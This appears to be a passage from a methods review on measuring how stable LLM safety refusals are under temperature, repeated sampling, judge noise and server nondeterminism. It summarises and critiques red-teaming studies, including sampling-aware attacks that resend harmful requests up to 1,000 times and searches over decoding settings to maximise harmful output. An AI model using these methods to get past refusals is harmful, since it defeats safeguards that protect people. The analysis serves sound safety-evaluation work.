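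The size of the fall supports that kind of explanation. According to Larsen's other totals, the four models complied in about 6.2% of all replies, so the three lower temperatures must average a little over 7%. If a model could only comply or refuse, raising the temperature could at most halve its compliance rate. Prompts it usually answers would still have at least a 50% chance of an answer, and prompts it usually refuses would only become more likely to get one. A fall from 7% to 3% is more than half, so some compliant replies must have been replaced by something else, such as partial answers or garbled text, unless the 3.0% describes a different set of replies from the other totals.

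Larsen also estimated how many attempts a user would need to get a harmful answer. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For these, the median expected number of attempts was two, which means that in at least half of them the model complies at least half the time. Those combinations are poor evidence for Larsen's suggestion that repeated asking can defeat refusals even on prompts that a model usually refuses.

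Within each model, prompts that the model complied with more often had a lower SSI, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Larsen concludes that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests, which may well be true, but part of the correlation follows from how the SSI is calculated. When a model refuses most prompts every time, those prompts have zero compliance and a perfect SSI, and occasional compliance on any other prompt automatically lowers that prompt's SSI.

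### Copyright requests

Much of the instability comes from copyright requests. Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 categories by keyword search. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable (an SSI below 0.8), and their mean SSI was 0.568. The unstable share was 22% for the 118 hacking prompts, 20% for the 30 misinformation prompts, and zero for the 15 self-harm prompts.

The most likely explanation is that the policy on song lyrics is unclear. A model should plainly refuse to give instructions for self-harm, but its safety training may never have taught it whether reciting a song lyric is harmful. If so, the model could have nearly equal scores for refusing and complying, and any temperature above zero would then produce flips. The judge's instructions are also unclear, because they list three labels without explaining whether a summary of the song or a misremembered verse counts as compliance.

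The category figures don't quite match Larsen's overall totals, though. Together, 89.3% of 112, 22% of 118 and 20% of 30 come to about 132 unstable prompts. The highest overall figure is 14.3% of 876, or 125 prompts, for Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the same model has only 91 unstable prompts, fewer than the 100 or so in the copyright category alone, and no model has more than 105. Larsen does not state which model and judge the category figures describe. The Llama judge's labels fit best, because some prompts may match the keywords of two categories, and an overlap of seven prompts is more plausible than the 41 that the Claude judge's labels would require for Llama 3.1 8B. The copyright prompts' compliance rate also matches the Llama judge's total for that model.

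If so, copyright requests account for about 100 of the 125 unstable prompts, and only about 3% or 4% of the other 764 prompts are unstable. The same model would look several times more stable on a benchmark without copyright requests, so evaluators who compare models on different prompt lists could easily mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in safety training.

Larsen also tested whether the wording of a prompt predicts instability. Prompts with obviously dangerous words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18 with the SSI), and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). Each feature explains less than 5% of the variation. Copyright requests probably account for some of this too, since few of them would contain dangerous words.

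### How many runs are enough

Larsen drew small samples from the labels that the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave to Llama 3.1 8B's responses, and checked how often a sample's most common label matched the full set's. The full set was 20 runs when temperatures were pooled and five runs at a single temperature.

| Runs per prompt | Pooled temperatures | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
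| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

The 100% entries are true by construction, because the sample is then the whole set. The first row equals the mean SSI, since the chance that one random run has a prompt's most common label is that prompt's SSI. The second row is inflated at a fixed temperature, because three of the five runs are compared with a majority they helped to form.

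Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when pooling. This is reasonable advice for finding each prompt's usual label, but it is bad advice for measuring risk unless the evaluator keeps the count of each label rather than only the majority label. Suppose a model answers every prompt harmfully 5% of the time. A single run per prompt would give the correct rate on average. Under a majority vote, almost every prompt would be labeled a refusal, and adding runs would bring the reported rate of harmful answers closer to zero.

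### What two judges and identical replies reveal

Judge errors account for some of the flips that Larsen counts. Two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the same 35,005 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62, but agreed much less about which replies were compliant. Haiku labelled 2,915 replies as compliant and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 1,955, but only 1,417 replies got that label from both. When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop is an imperfect estimate of judge error, because the filter also removes replies that really were borderline.

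A second check used prompts for which a model produced exactly the same text five times at temperature 0. Llama did this for 643 of the 876 prompts and Qwen 2.5 for 154. The judge should always give identical text the same label, but its label changed for one of Llama's 643 prompts and nine of Qwen 2.5's 154. At least nine of the 81 flips recorded for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge changed its label equally often on Qwen 2.5's other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81. Nobody knows whether it did, and Larsen could not run this check on Qwen 3 or Gemma. The Claude judge ran at a temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

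Flips at temperature 0 therefore come from both server effects and judge noise, which are probably still present at higher temperatures. Subtracting the flip rate at temperature 0 from the rate at temperature 1 roughly estimates what sampling adds: 18.5 points for Llama, 13.6 for Qwen 2.5, 7.7 for Gemma and 6.4 for Qwen 3. By this measure, Qwen 2.5 is about twice as sensitive to temperature as Qwen 3, although their pooled flip rates are nearly the same.

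### Hosted models in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues also found that results on individual prompts change more than the average does, in hosted models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Their configurations vary only temperature and top-p, and always change both together, so their effects cannot be separated: temperature 0.4 with top-p 1.0, 0.7 with 0.9, 1.0 with 0.95, and 1.3 with 1.0. They ran each of sixteen models under two to four of these configurations, with ten replies to each of 3,150 prompts.

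Changing the configuration moved a model's overall rate of unsafe replies by 0.26 to 2.51 percentage points, with a median of about 0.8. The smallest of these differences are about what chance would produce with 31,500 replies per configuration. Agreement on individual prompts was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.48 and 0.76 and a median of 0.59. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest change in overall rate and Claude 3 Haiku had the smallest, but their kappas were almost the same (0.55 and 0.53).

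Agreement fell surprisingly little as the settings grew further apart. The median kappa was 0.66 between the two coolest configurations and 0.56 between the coolest and the hottest. Much of the disagreement probably comes from drawing new replies rather than from changing the settings, and two batches of replies under identical settings might have a kappa only slightly above 0.66. Without a baseline from identical settings, a moderate kappa across configurations is weak evidence that the configurations matter.

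### Reasoning models

Temperature seems to have a larger effect on the safety of reasoning models. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied the sampling settings of two reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Safety declined as temperature rose, while top-p and top-k had no significant effect. For the 7B model, the share of requests on which every reply was safe fell from 30% to below 20% as temperature rose to 1.2.

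Jiang and colleagues' Safe@K, the share of requests for which all K replies are safe, depends on both the average safety of a model's replies and how much replies to the same request vary. With its developer's default settings, the 8B model gave safe replies 47.7% of the time on a 60-request version of StrongREJECT, but all five replies were safe for only 18.3% of the requests. With the same 47.7% average, a model that treated each request the same way every time would have a Safe@5 of 47.7%, while a model with the same chance of a safe reply on every request would have a Safe@5 of 2.5%. Safe@K can therefore fall because replies to the same request have become more varied, even if the average hasn't changed.

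Jiang and colleagues also tracked the share of single replies that were safe, and they conclude that overall safety degrades as temperature rises. The two-option model does not predict this. Both language models already gave unsafe replies to StrongREJECT more than half the time, so a higher temperature should have made them slightly safer, if anything. A plausible reason is that hundreds of tokens of reasoning give high-temperature sampling many more chances to lead away from a refusal, but the experiment does not test this.

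On StrongREJECT, seven of the 12 reasoning models in the same study were safer with sampling at their default settings than with greedy decoding. This appears to be the opposite effect, but the greedy runs used all 310 requests and the sampled runs used the 60-request version, so the difference could come from the prompts.

Extra safety training does not remove the effect of temperature. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) introduces a method that trains a reasoning model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. The attack success rate of the two models trained this way still rose with temperature, and rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests. Raising top-p and top-k also increased it, but by less. The two-option model predicts an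 increase with temperature for these models because they had learned to refuse. It would also explain the sharper rise on disguised requests if disguise shrinks the margin in favour of refusal.

### Fine-tuned models

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on ordinary instruction data with no safety content, repeating each training run with five random seeds. They tested the resulting models on the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The average share of requests fulfilled was always higher at 0.7 for the Llama-based models, but temperature made no visible difference for the Mistral-based ones.

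The result for Llama is uncertain because the ranges across training seeds overlap heavily. Fraser and colleagues note that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have reached a different conclusion. In the most extreme case, models trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled from 73% to 82% of requests at temperature 0.7, depending on the training seeds. A training seed controls the randomness of training and so produces a different model, whereas a sampling seed, the kind Larsen varied, only produces a different reply from the same model.

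The experiment also can't establish that the difference comes from the model families, because the Mistral model is about seven times larger. The fine-tuned Llama models were already fulfilling most requests, so the two-option model would predict less harm at a higher temperature. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, especially in small models, and the judge may have counted some repetitive replies as unfulfilled, which would make temperature 0 look safer than it is. Fraser and colleagues also used min-p sampling at temperature 0.7, which discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. In the two-option model, this rule removes compliance whenever the margin in favor of refusal is above 1.6, so it would hide the effect of temperature on all firmly refused requests.

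### Searching for safer or more harmful settings

*SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) searched over many settings at once for combinations that made Qwen 3.5 0.8B less harmful while keeping its replies relevant to the request. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best configurations in each round and recombines them. The search covered temperature, top-p, top-k, reply length, three system prompts and the repetition penalty. A repetition penalty above 1 makes tokens already in the text less likely, and one below 1 makes them more likely. The tuned model was much less harmful than the original. The repetition penalty was the most important setting, and in all the best configurations it was below 1, which encourages repetition.

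This is weak evidence that decoding settings can make a model safe. The search used one very small model and only two prompts, as d'Aloisio and colleagues acknowledge. Every tuned configuration also included a system prompt that asked for safe or harmless behaviour, while the original model had none, so the system prompt may explain much of the improvement. The relevance score measures similarity between the reply and the request, so a reply that keeps repeating the words of the request could score well without being useful.

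The preliminary test in d'Aloisio and colleagues is more informative about stability. They sent 137 harmful prompts to four small models, three times each, with default settings. Qwen 3.5 0.8B gave harmful replies 46.7% of the time, and 74.5% of the prompts drew at least one. That second figure would be 46.7% if the prompt alone determined the outcome, and 85% if every prompt had the same chance of a harmful reply. The result is much closer to 85%, so whether a given prompt drew a harmful reply was largely a matter of chance. For Llama 3.2 1B, 5.6% of replies were harmful, and ten prompts (7.3%) drew at least one, compared with the 16% expected if every prompt had the same chance. Its failures were mostly tied to particular prompts, though ten prompts are very few to judge by.

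*Code Red!* (2025) searched in the opposite direction. It imitated a malicious user by tuning temperature, top-p, top-k and the repetition penalty on ten models to make their replies to harmful programming requests as harmful as possible. Harmfulness changed little, and temperature was the most important setting. The two searches disagree about the repetition penalty, which is one more reason to doubt that SafeTune's result would carry over to other models. However, *Code Red!* tried only ten steps per model, which is few for four settings, so more harmful combinations may exist.

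## Rare failures under repeated sampling

A test with a few replies per prompt will usually miss a failure that happens once in a hundred replies, but someone who sends the same request a few hundred times will probably see it. If a prompt has harmful-response probability p and the replies are independent, all n replies are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one harmful reply in n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

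| p | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each sample independently has a small probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n samples is close to n times p while n is well below 1/p. It reaches about 63% at n = 1/p and 95% at about n = 3/p.

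The formula holds only if the replies are independent. If a server stored its first reply and returned it every time, a thousand requests would be no riskier than one. Weaker positive dependence between replies would also make the true chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives.

### Why the average probability misleads

The p in the formula applies to a single prompt, while the safety level is an average over prompts. Using the safety level as p overstates the share of prompts that fail at least once, unless every prompt has the same p. Suppose one prompt never gets a harmful answer and another gets one 10% of the time. Their average is 5%, for which the formula gives 40% after ten replies and 99% after 100. The second prompt has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten replies and an almost 100% chance in 100. Since the first prompt never fails, the true averages are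 33% and 50%.

If 100 people each send one randomly chosen request, the average rate of harmful answers is enough to calculate the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer. That chance is 1 − (1 − L)^100, where L is the safety level (the average rate), however the failures are spread over the prompts.

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent each of the first 100 HarmBench requests, undisguised, to four open-weight models up to 1,000 times per model, with top-p and top-k off. Two of the models have extra protection: a Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers, and a Llama 2 7B trained to go back to refusing after it has started to comply. A request counts as answered if any reply scores above 0.5 on StrongREJECT's harm scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Where a table cell has two values, the first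 is for temperature 0.7 and the second for 1.0.

| Model | Greedy, 1 reply | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% / 7% | 19% / 16% | 32% / 35% | 45% / 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% / 12% | 31% / 31% | 44% / 56% | 61% / 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 3% | 4% / 3% | 9% / 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra training | 0% | 0% / 1% | 2% / 2% | 4% / 5% | 9% / 9% |

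(The original table has three values for one reply but only two for larger numbers. The two almost certainly belong to 0.7 and 1.0, since there is little point in repeating a greedy reply.)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula with the 12% average predicts that 72% of requests fail within ten replies, but the observed share is 31%. A request usually fails within n replies if its p is well above 1/n, so the row also shows roughly how p varies across requests. At temperature 0.7, about 31% of requests have a p above roughly one in ten, another 13% have a p between one in ten and one in 100, and another 17% between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

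With one reply per request, greedy decoding looks slightly more harmful for this model than sampling, 16% against 12%, but the difference is four requests, too few to mean much. Temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 have equal rates at one reply and at ten, but differ by 12 percentage points at 100. In the two-option model, where a reply can only refuse or comply, a prompt with a margin of 6 in favour of refusal gets a harmful answer 0.019% of the time at temperature 0.7 and 0.25% of the time at temperature 1.0. Ten replies would almost never include a harmful answer at either temperature. Over 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one is 17% at temperature 0.7 and 92% at temperature 1.0.

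Counting a prompt as a failure if any reply is judged harmful also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly labelled one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, the results of a single run would hardly change, but 63% of safe prompts would appear to fail within 1,000 replies. The judge must make far fewer mistakes than that on plain refusals here, because the two protected models appear to fail on only 9% to 13% of prompts. It could still make mistakes more often on the other two models if those models give more harmless replies that don't look like refusals.

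### What a clean record proves

If a model gives n harmless replies to a prompt and no harmful ones, its p could still be well above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is above about 20.

| Harmless replies, no harmful ones | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
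| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Most prompts with three clean runs probably have a p far below the 63% bound, but the three runs alone aren't enough to establish that.

What an evaluator can conclude from clean replies also depends on whether they come from one prompt or many. With 300 clean replies to one prompt, an evaluator can put that prompt's p below 1%. With one clean reply to each of 300 randomly chosen prompts, the evaluator can put the safety level below 1%, but any single prompt could still fail half the time. With three clean replies to each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the evaluator can only put the safety level below 3%, because repeating a prompt adds no information if the model behaves like model A.

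### Two papers on one stress test

Broadwater's Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing is named after the practice of stressing electronic parts to make hidden faults appear sooner. The main test used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Its 90 prompts were five from each of 18 categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organised by the risk categories in regulations and company policies. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies.

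For comparison, Broadwater ran a shallow test on the same prompts, with three replies each at temperature 0. A safe reply scored 1, a reply that neither clearly refused nor gave harmful guidance scored 0.5, and a harmful or garbled one scored 0. GPT-OSS averaged 0.989 and Gemma 0.978. In the test with 100 replies, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's replies and 19.5% of Gemma's failed in some way. GPT-OSS did better in both tests, but the gap between the models grew from about one point to nearly 12.

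Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models. But the number of replies can't explain the different results from the shallow and deeper tests, because an average over three replies per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100. Scoring the deeper test's labels by the shallow test's rule would give GPT-OSS about 0.92 and Gemma about 0.88. Chance would move Gemma's shallow score by only about 0.02 either way, so the reported 0.978 is much too high to be due to chance. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the judging or in how the scores were combined.

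*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports the same method, four models and calibration results, so it is not independent confirmation, although it gives the number of prompts as about 225. It claims that repeated sampling systematically changed the ranking of the models but does not name any that changed places. Its shallow test had already separated one model, which failed in 31.9% of replies, from the other three, which failed in roughly 7% to 11%. Together, the two papers are weak evidence that a deeper test changes the ranking.

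Both papers also emphasise that fewer prompts remain free of failures when the model answers each one more times, as the at-least-one formula predicts. If a model has a 5% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt, about 86% of prompts will have no failures after three replies each, and about 0.6% after 100. A test with few replies per prompt therefore overstates the share of prompts on which the model never fails, but it doesn't systematically underestimate the model's failure rate.

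The two papers report different effects of temperature. On a separate calibration list, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In the main test, the reliability-gaps paper reports more failures at higher temperatures, while the stress-testing paper reports little change for three models and a fall for GPT-OSS, from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of that fall must come from less gibberish, because harmful replies and failures to refuse together made up only 1.7% of GPT-OSS's replies at temperature 0 and so could account for at most 1.7 of the roughly five percentage points.

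The 100 replies at temperature 0 are also less informative than they seem. They probably differ only where server effects change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Without a near-tie, all 100 replies would be identical, and the 3% bound on the failure rate for 100 clean replies would be much too low for anyone who uses the model at a higher temperature.

Broadwater multiplies failure rates by the number of requests to get expected incidents, about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. This calculation is more robust than the at-least-one formula because it doesn't assume that failures are independent. But it applies only to requests like those on the list. Most real users ask for nothing harmful, and the same Gemma model failed less than a third as often on the calibration prompts. Broadwater estimates that 50 replies to each of 225 prompts would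 cost about $0.95 per model, including the judge, so small models are cheap enough to test repeatedly.

### Forecasting from small tests

Developers cannot send a model a billion requests before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of a few hundred requests to try to predict what failures a much larger number would reveal. This is difficult because much of the risk often comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to cause a failure, and a small test will probably miss them.

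Their method extrapolates from the worst requests in the test. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k log n

and fit the constants c and k to the ten requests with the highest p. In other words, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 request has a p of 0.0001% and the one-in-1,000 request has a p of 0.01%. The factor is then two thirds, and the method predicts a p of about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 request and 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 request. The support for this assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave. The theory allows three shapes for the extreme tail under fairly general conditions, and the method assumes one of them, the Gumbel.

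For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they calculated the probability that various Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling, but the measure excludes harmful replies worded differently. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

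The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the forecasts did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

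Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of n different requests gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

With 1,000 test requests and up to 500,000 simulated requests, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. The combined chance of a failure could be high even when no single request was likely to cause one.

A smaller experiment was closer to ordinary safety testing. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each request 100 or 500 times, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword. This criterion is rough, since a harmless reply could contain the keyword too. The forecast of the highest p, the probability that a request draws a harmful reply, was off by 0.17 on average. It was right three quarters of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

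All these forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users find new applications for it. Jones and colleagues never tested a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand requests to a billion spans six. The forecasts also often miss by a factor of ten, so a predicted twofold difference between two models means little.

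### Which rate to compare

The single-reply rate and the many-reply rate can rank the same two models differently. In an invented example, model E always answers the same 2% of prompts and refuses the rest, while model F answers each prompt 0.5% of the time.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 100,000 single requests | 2,000 | 500 |
| Prompts that fail within 5 tries | 2% | 2.5% |
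| Prompts that fail within 200 tries | 2% | 63% |

F is four times safer than E for people who ask once, but E is safer against someone who asks five or more times. The real Llama and Qwen models whose order changed after 1,000 replies per prompt showed a similar pattern.

The single-reply rate is the better basis for comparing models when harm grows with the number of bad answers, as with insults or casual misinformation. Multiplying it by the expected number of harmful requests gives the expected number of harmful answers, so halving the rate halves the expected harm. The many-reply rate is better when one answer is enough to cause serious harm and the person asking can try again. Retrying after a refusal is easy because anyone can recognize a refusal, but it works less well for someone who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

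The number of tries per prompt should match how people can use the model. A program that retries failed requests might make three or four attempts. A provider can suspend an account after repeated harmful requests, but nobody can stop a user who has downloaded an open-weight model from asking 10,000 times. Using a very large number for every model would be a mistake, because a prompt that fails once in 1,000 replies would then count the same as one that fails every time. The 71% for Llama 3.1 8B at 1,000 replies includes both kinds of prompt.

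Evaluators don't have to choose before they run the test. If h of the n recorded replies to a prompt are harmful, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one harmful reply is

1 − C(n − h, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two harmful replies in 100, this gives 2% for one try and 19% for ten. Averaged over prompts, it estimates the share that would fail within k tries, without assuming that all prompts are alike. The same 100 replies per prompt can therefore support comparisons at one, ten and 100 tries, but a comparison at 1,000 tries needs either more replies or a forecast.

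## Instability that comes from the server or the judge

A label can change between runs even when the model's decision is not random. The server that runs the model can compute slightly different scores for the same text, and the judge can label similar replies differently. Both effects raise flip rates, and judge errors also bias the measured safety level.

### Why temperature 0 is not repeatable

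Computers store a language model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

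The scores for one user's request depend slightly on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch to save time, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. A common explanation is that the parallel cores of a graphics processor may finish their work in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong. Kernels normally add in a fixed order, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

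Under greedy decoding, such small differences change the reply only when the two highest-scoring tokens have almost the same score. The model then computes every later token from a different text, so the rest of the reply can differ too. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

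Server noise should affect refusals less than biographies, since a model usually starts refusing in its first few words and a later divergence changes only the wording. The exception is a prompt for which refusing and complying are almost tied. In the two-option model at temperature 0, changing the margin by 0.01 can switch the response to such a prompt from always refusing to always complying. At temperature 1, the same change moves the chance of compliance by at most 0.25 percentage points. Server noise therefore matters most at temperature 0, which evaluators use to avoid randomness.

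### Hosted models at temperature 0

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The table shows some of their results for individual questions.

| Model and question set | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
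|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, humorous film and band names | 95% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 89% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B, college mathematics | 25% | 0% |

GPT-4o never gave the same text all ten times for any question in either set, yet its answers were very stable on one set and unstable on the other. Variation in the text is therefore a poor guide to how often the decision changes. Longer replies were less stable, which makes sense because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. The mathematics figures probably overstate the problem for refusals, because one different step in a calculation can change the final answer, while rewording a refusal doesn't change the decision to refuse.

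Atil and colleagues got fully repeatable results when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own processors without speed optimisations. They could only speculate about why results varied on hosted servers, but the local result fits the batching explanation. Newer hosted models vary too. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compared ten replies per prompt at temperature 0 and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

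### Refusals in different batches

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop. Kadadekar sent the same prompts to three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters in batches of different sizes, always with greedy decoding. The safety prompts were plain or disguised harmful requests and questions that test for social bias. Questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as capability controls, to show how much batching changes answers in general. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%.

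Most of the apparent safety flips were scoring errors. Kadadekar had a reviewer read 63 candidate cases, and only 17 were genuine changes of behaviour. The rest were mistakes by the automatic scorer, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. The corrected safety flip rate is about 0.16%, almost the same as the uncorrected capability rate. (Multiplying the uncorrected safety rate of 0.51% by 17/63 gives 0.14%, so the correction must use a slightly different base.) If capability labels need little correction, as seems likely for multiple-choice answers, safety decisions were hardly more fragile than other answers. But the correction depends on a single reviewer and 17 cases.

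An extension to 15 models found no general excess either, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Kadadekar detected no link between this share and the type of safety training, but 15 models are too few to rule one out. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a label from a fixed scoring rule can't change unless the text does. The extension also relied on automatic scoring, so a model that reworded its replies more often gave the scorer more chances to make mistakes.

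It is unclear whether flips tend towards refusal or compliance. In the extension, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test of whether the other requests in a batch matter, 28 of 31 flips were towards unsafe behaviour. That test found no overall effect, but it could only have detected a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, about twice the flip rate of the most fragile of the 15 models. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

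In the kernel test, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study, using one type of server. With the standard kernels of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 22 of the 55 labels flipped again. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels flipped and no text changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips on that server. The test cannot show how common such flips are, because all 55 cases were chosen for having flipped before.

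A rate of 0.16% is far below Larsen's flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature 0. Larsen compared five runs instead of two conditions, which explains only a factor of about 2.5 when flips are rare. The rest of the gap probably comes from different models, the extra label for partial answers, borderline copyright requests and a judge that sometimes changed its label on identical replies.

### How judge noise creates flips

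Suppose a model refuses a prompt in every run, and the judge mislabels each reply with probability e, independently of the others. The prompt looks stable only if the judge is right every time or wrong every time. It therefore appears to flip in n runs with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n − e^n

| Judge's error rate | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
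| 5% | 9.5% | 22.6% | 64.2% |

If a judge is wrong 1% of the time, 18% of perfectly stable prompts appear to flip over 20 runs. With a 5% error rate, a perfectly stable model gets the same flip rates as model B, which actually answers each prompt harmfully 5% of the time.

The 18% figure is an upper bound for a judge with an average error rate of 1%, because it assumes that errors fall evenly on all prompts. One error is enough to make a stable prompt appear to flip, and further errors on the same prompt don't raise the count. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time on 5% of the prompts and never on the rest, its average error rate is still 1%, but only 4.9% of prompts appear to flip. If it always mislabels the same 1% of prompts, none appear to flip, although the measured safety level will be wrong. Plain refusals are easy to recognise, so real errors probably cluster on borderline replies,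 and the true figure for such a judge is likely to be well below 18%.

Evaluators can measure the judge's randomness by sending it the same stored replies twice. If g is the chance that the judge labels a particular reply harmful, two gradings of that reply differ with probability 2g(1 − g). Let D be the average of this over all replies, and F the two-run flip rate, which compares two separately generated replies to the same prompt. Then

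F − D = 2 × the average variance of g among replies to the same prompt

The right side contains only differences between replies, so subtracting D, the regrading disagreement, removes the judge's randomness exactly. If the two-run flip rate is 6% and D is 2%, differences between replies account for the remaining 4 percentage points. The subtraction doesn't work for flip rates over more than two runs.

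Regrading does not reveal errors that the judge makes consistently. If a judge always mistakes one wording of a refusal for compliance, a model that alternates between that wording and another that it labels correctly will appear to flip, even though D is zero. Kadadekar's false candidates included errors of this kind. The scorer followed fixed text patterns, so it always gave the same text the same label, yet 46 of the 63 candidate flips were false. Finding such errors requires comparing the judge's labels with human labels.

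### Correcting the attack success rate

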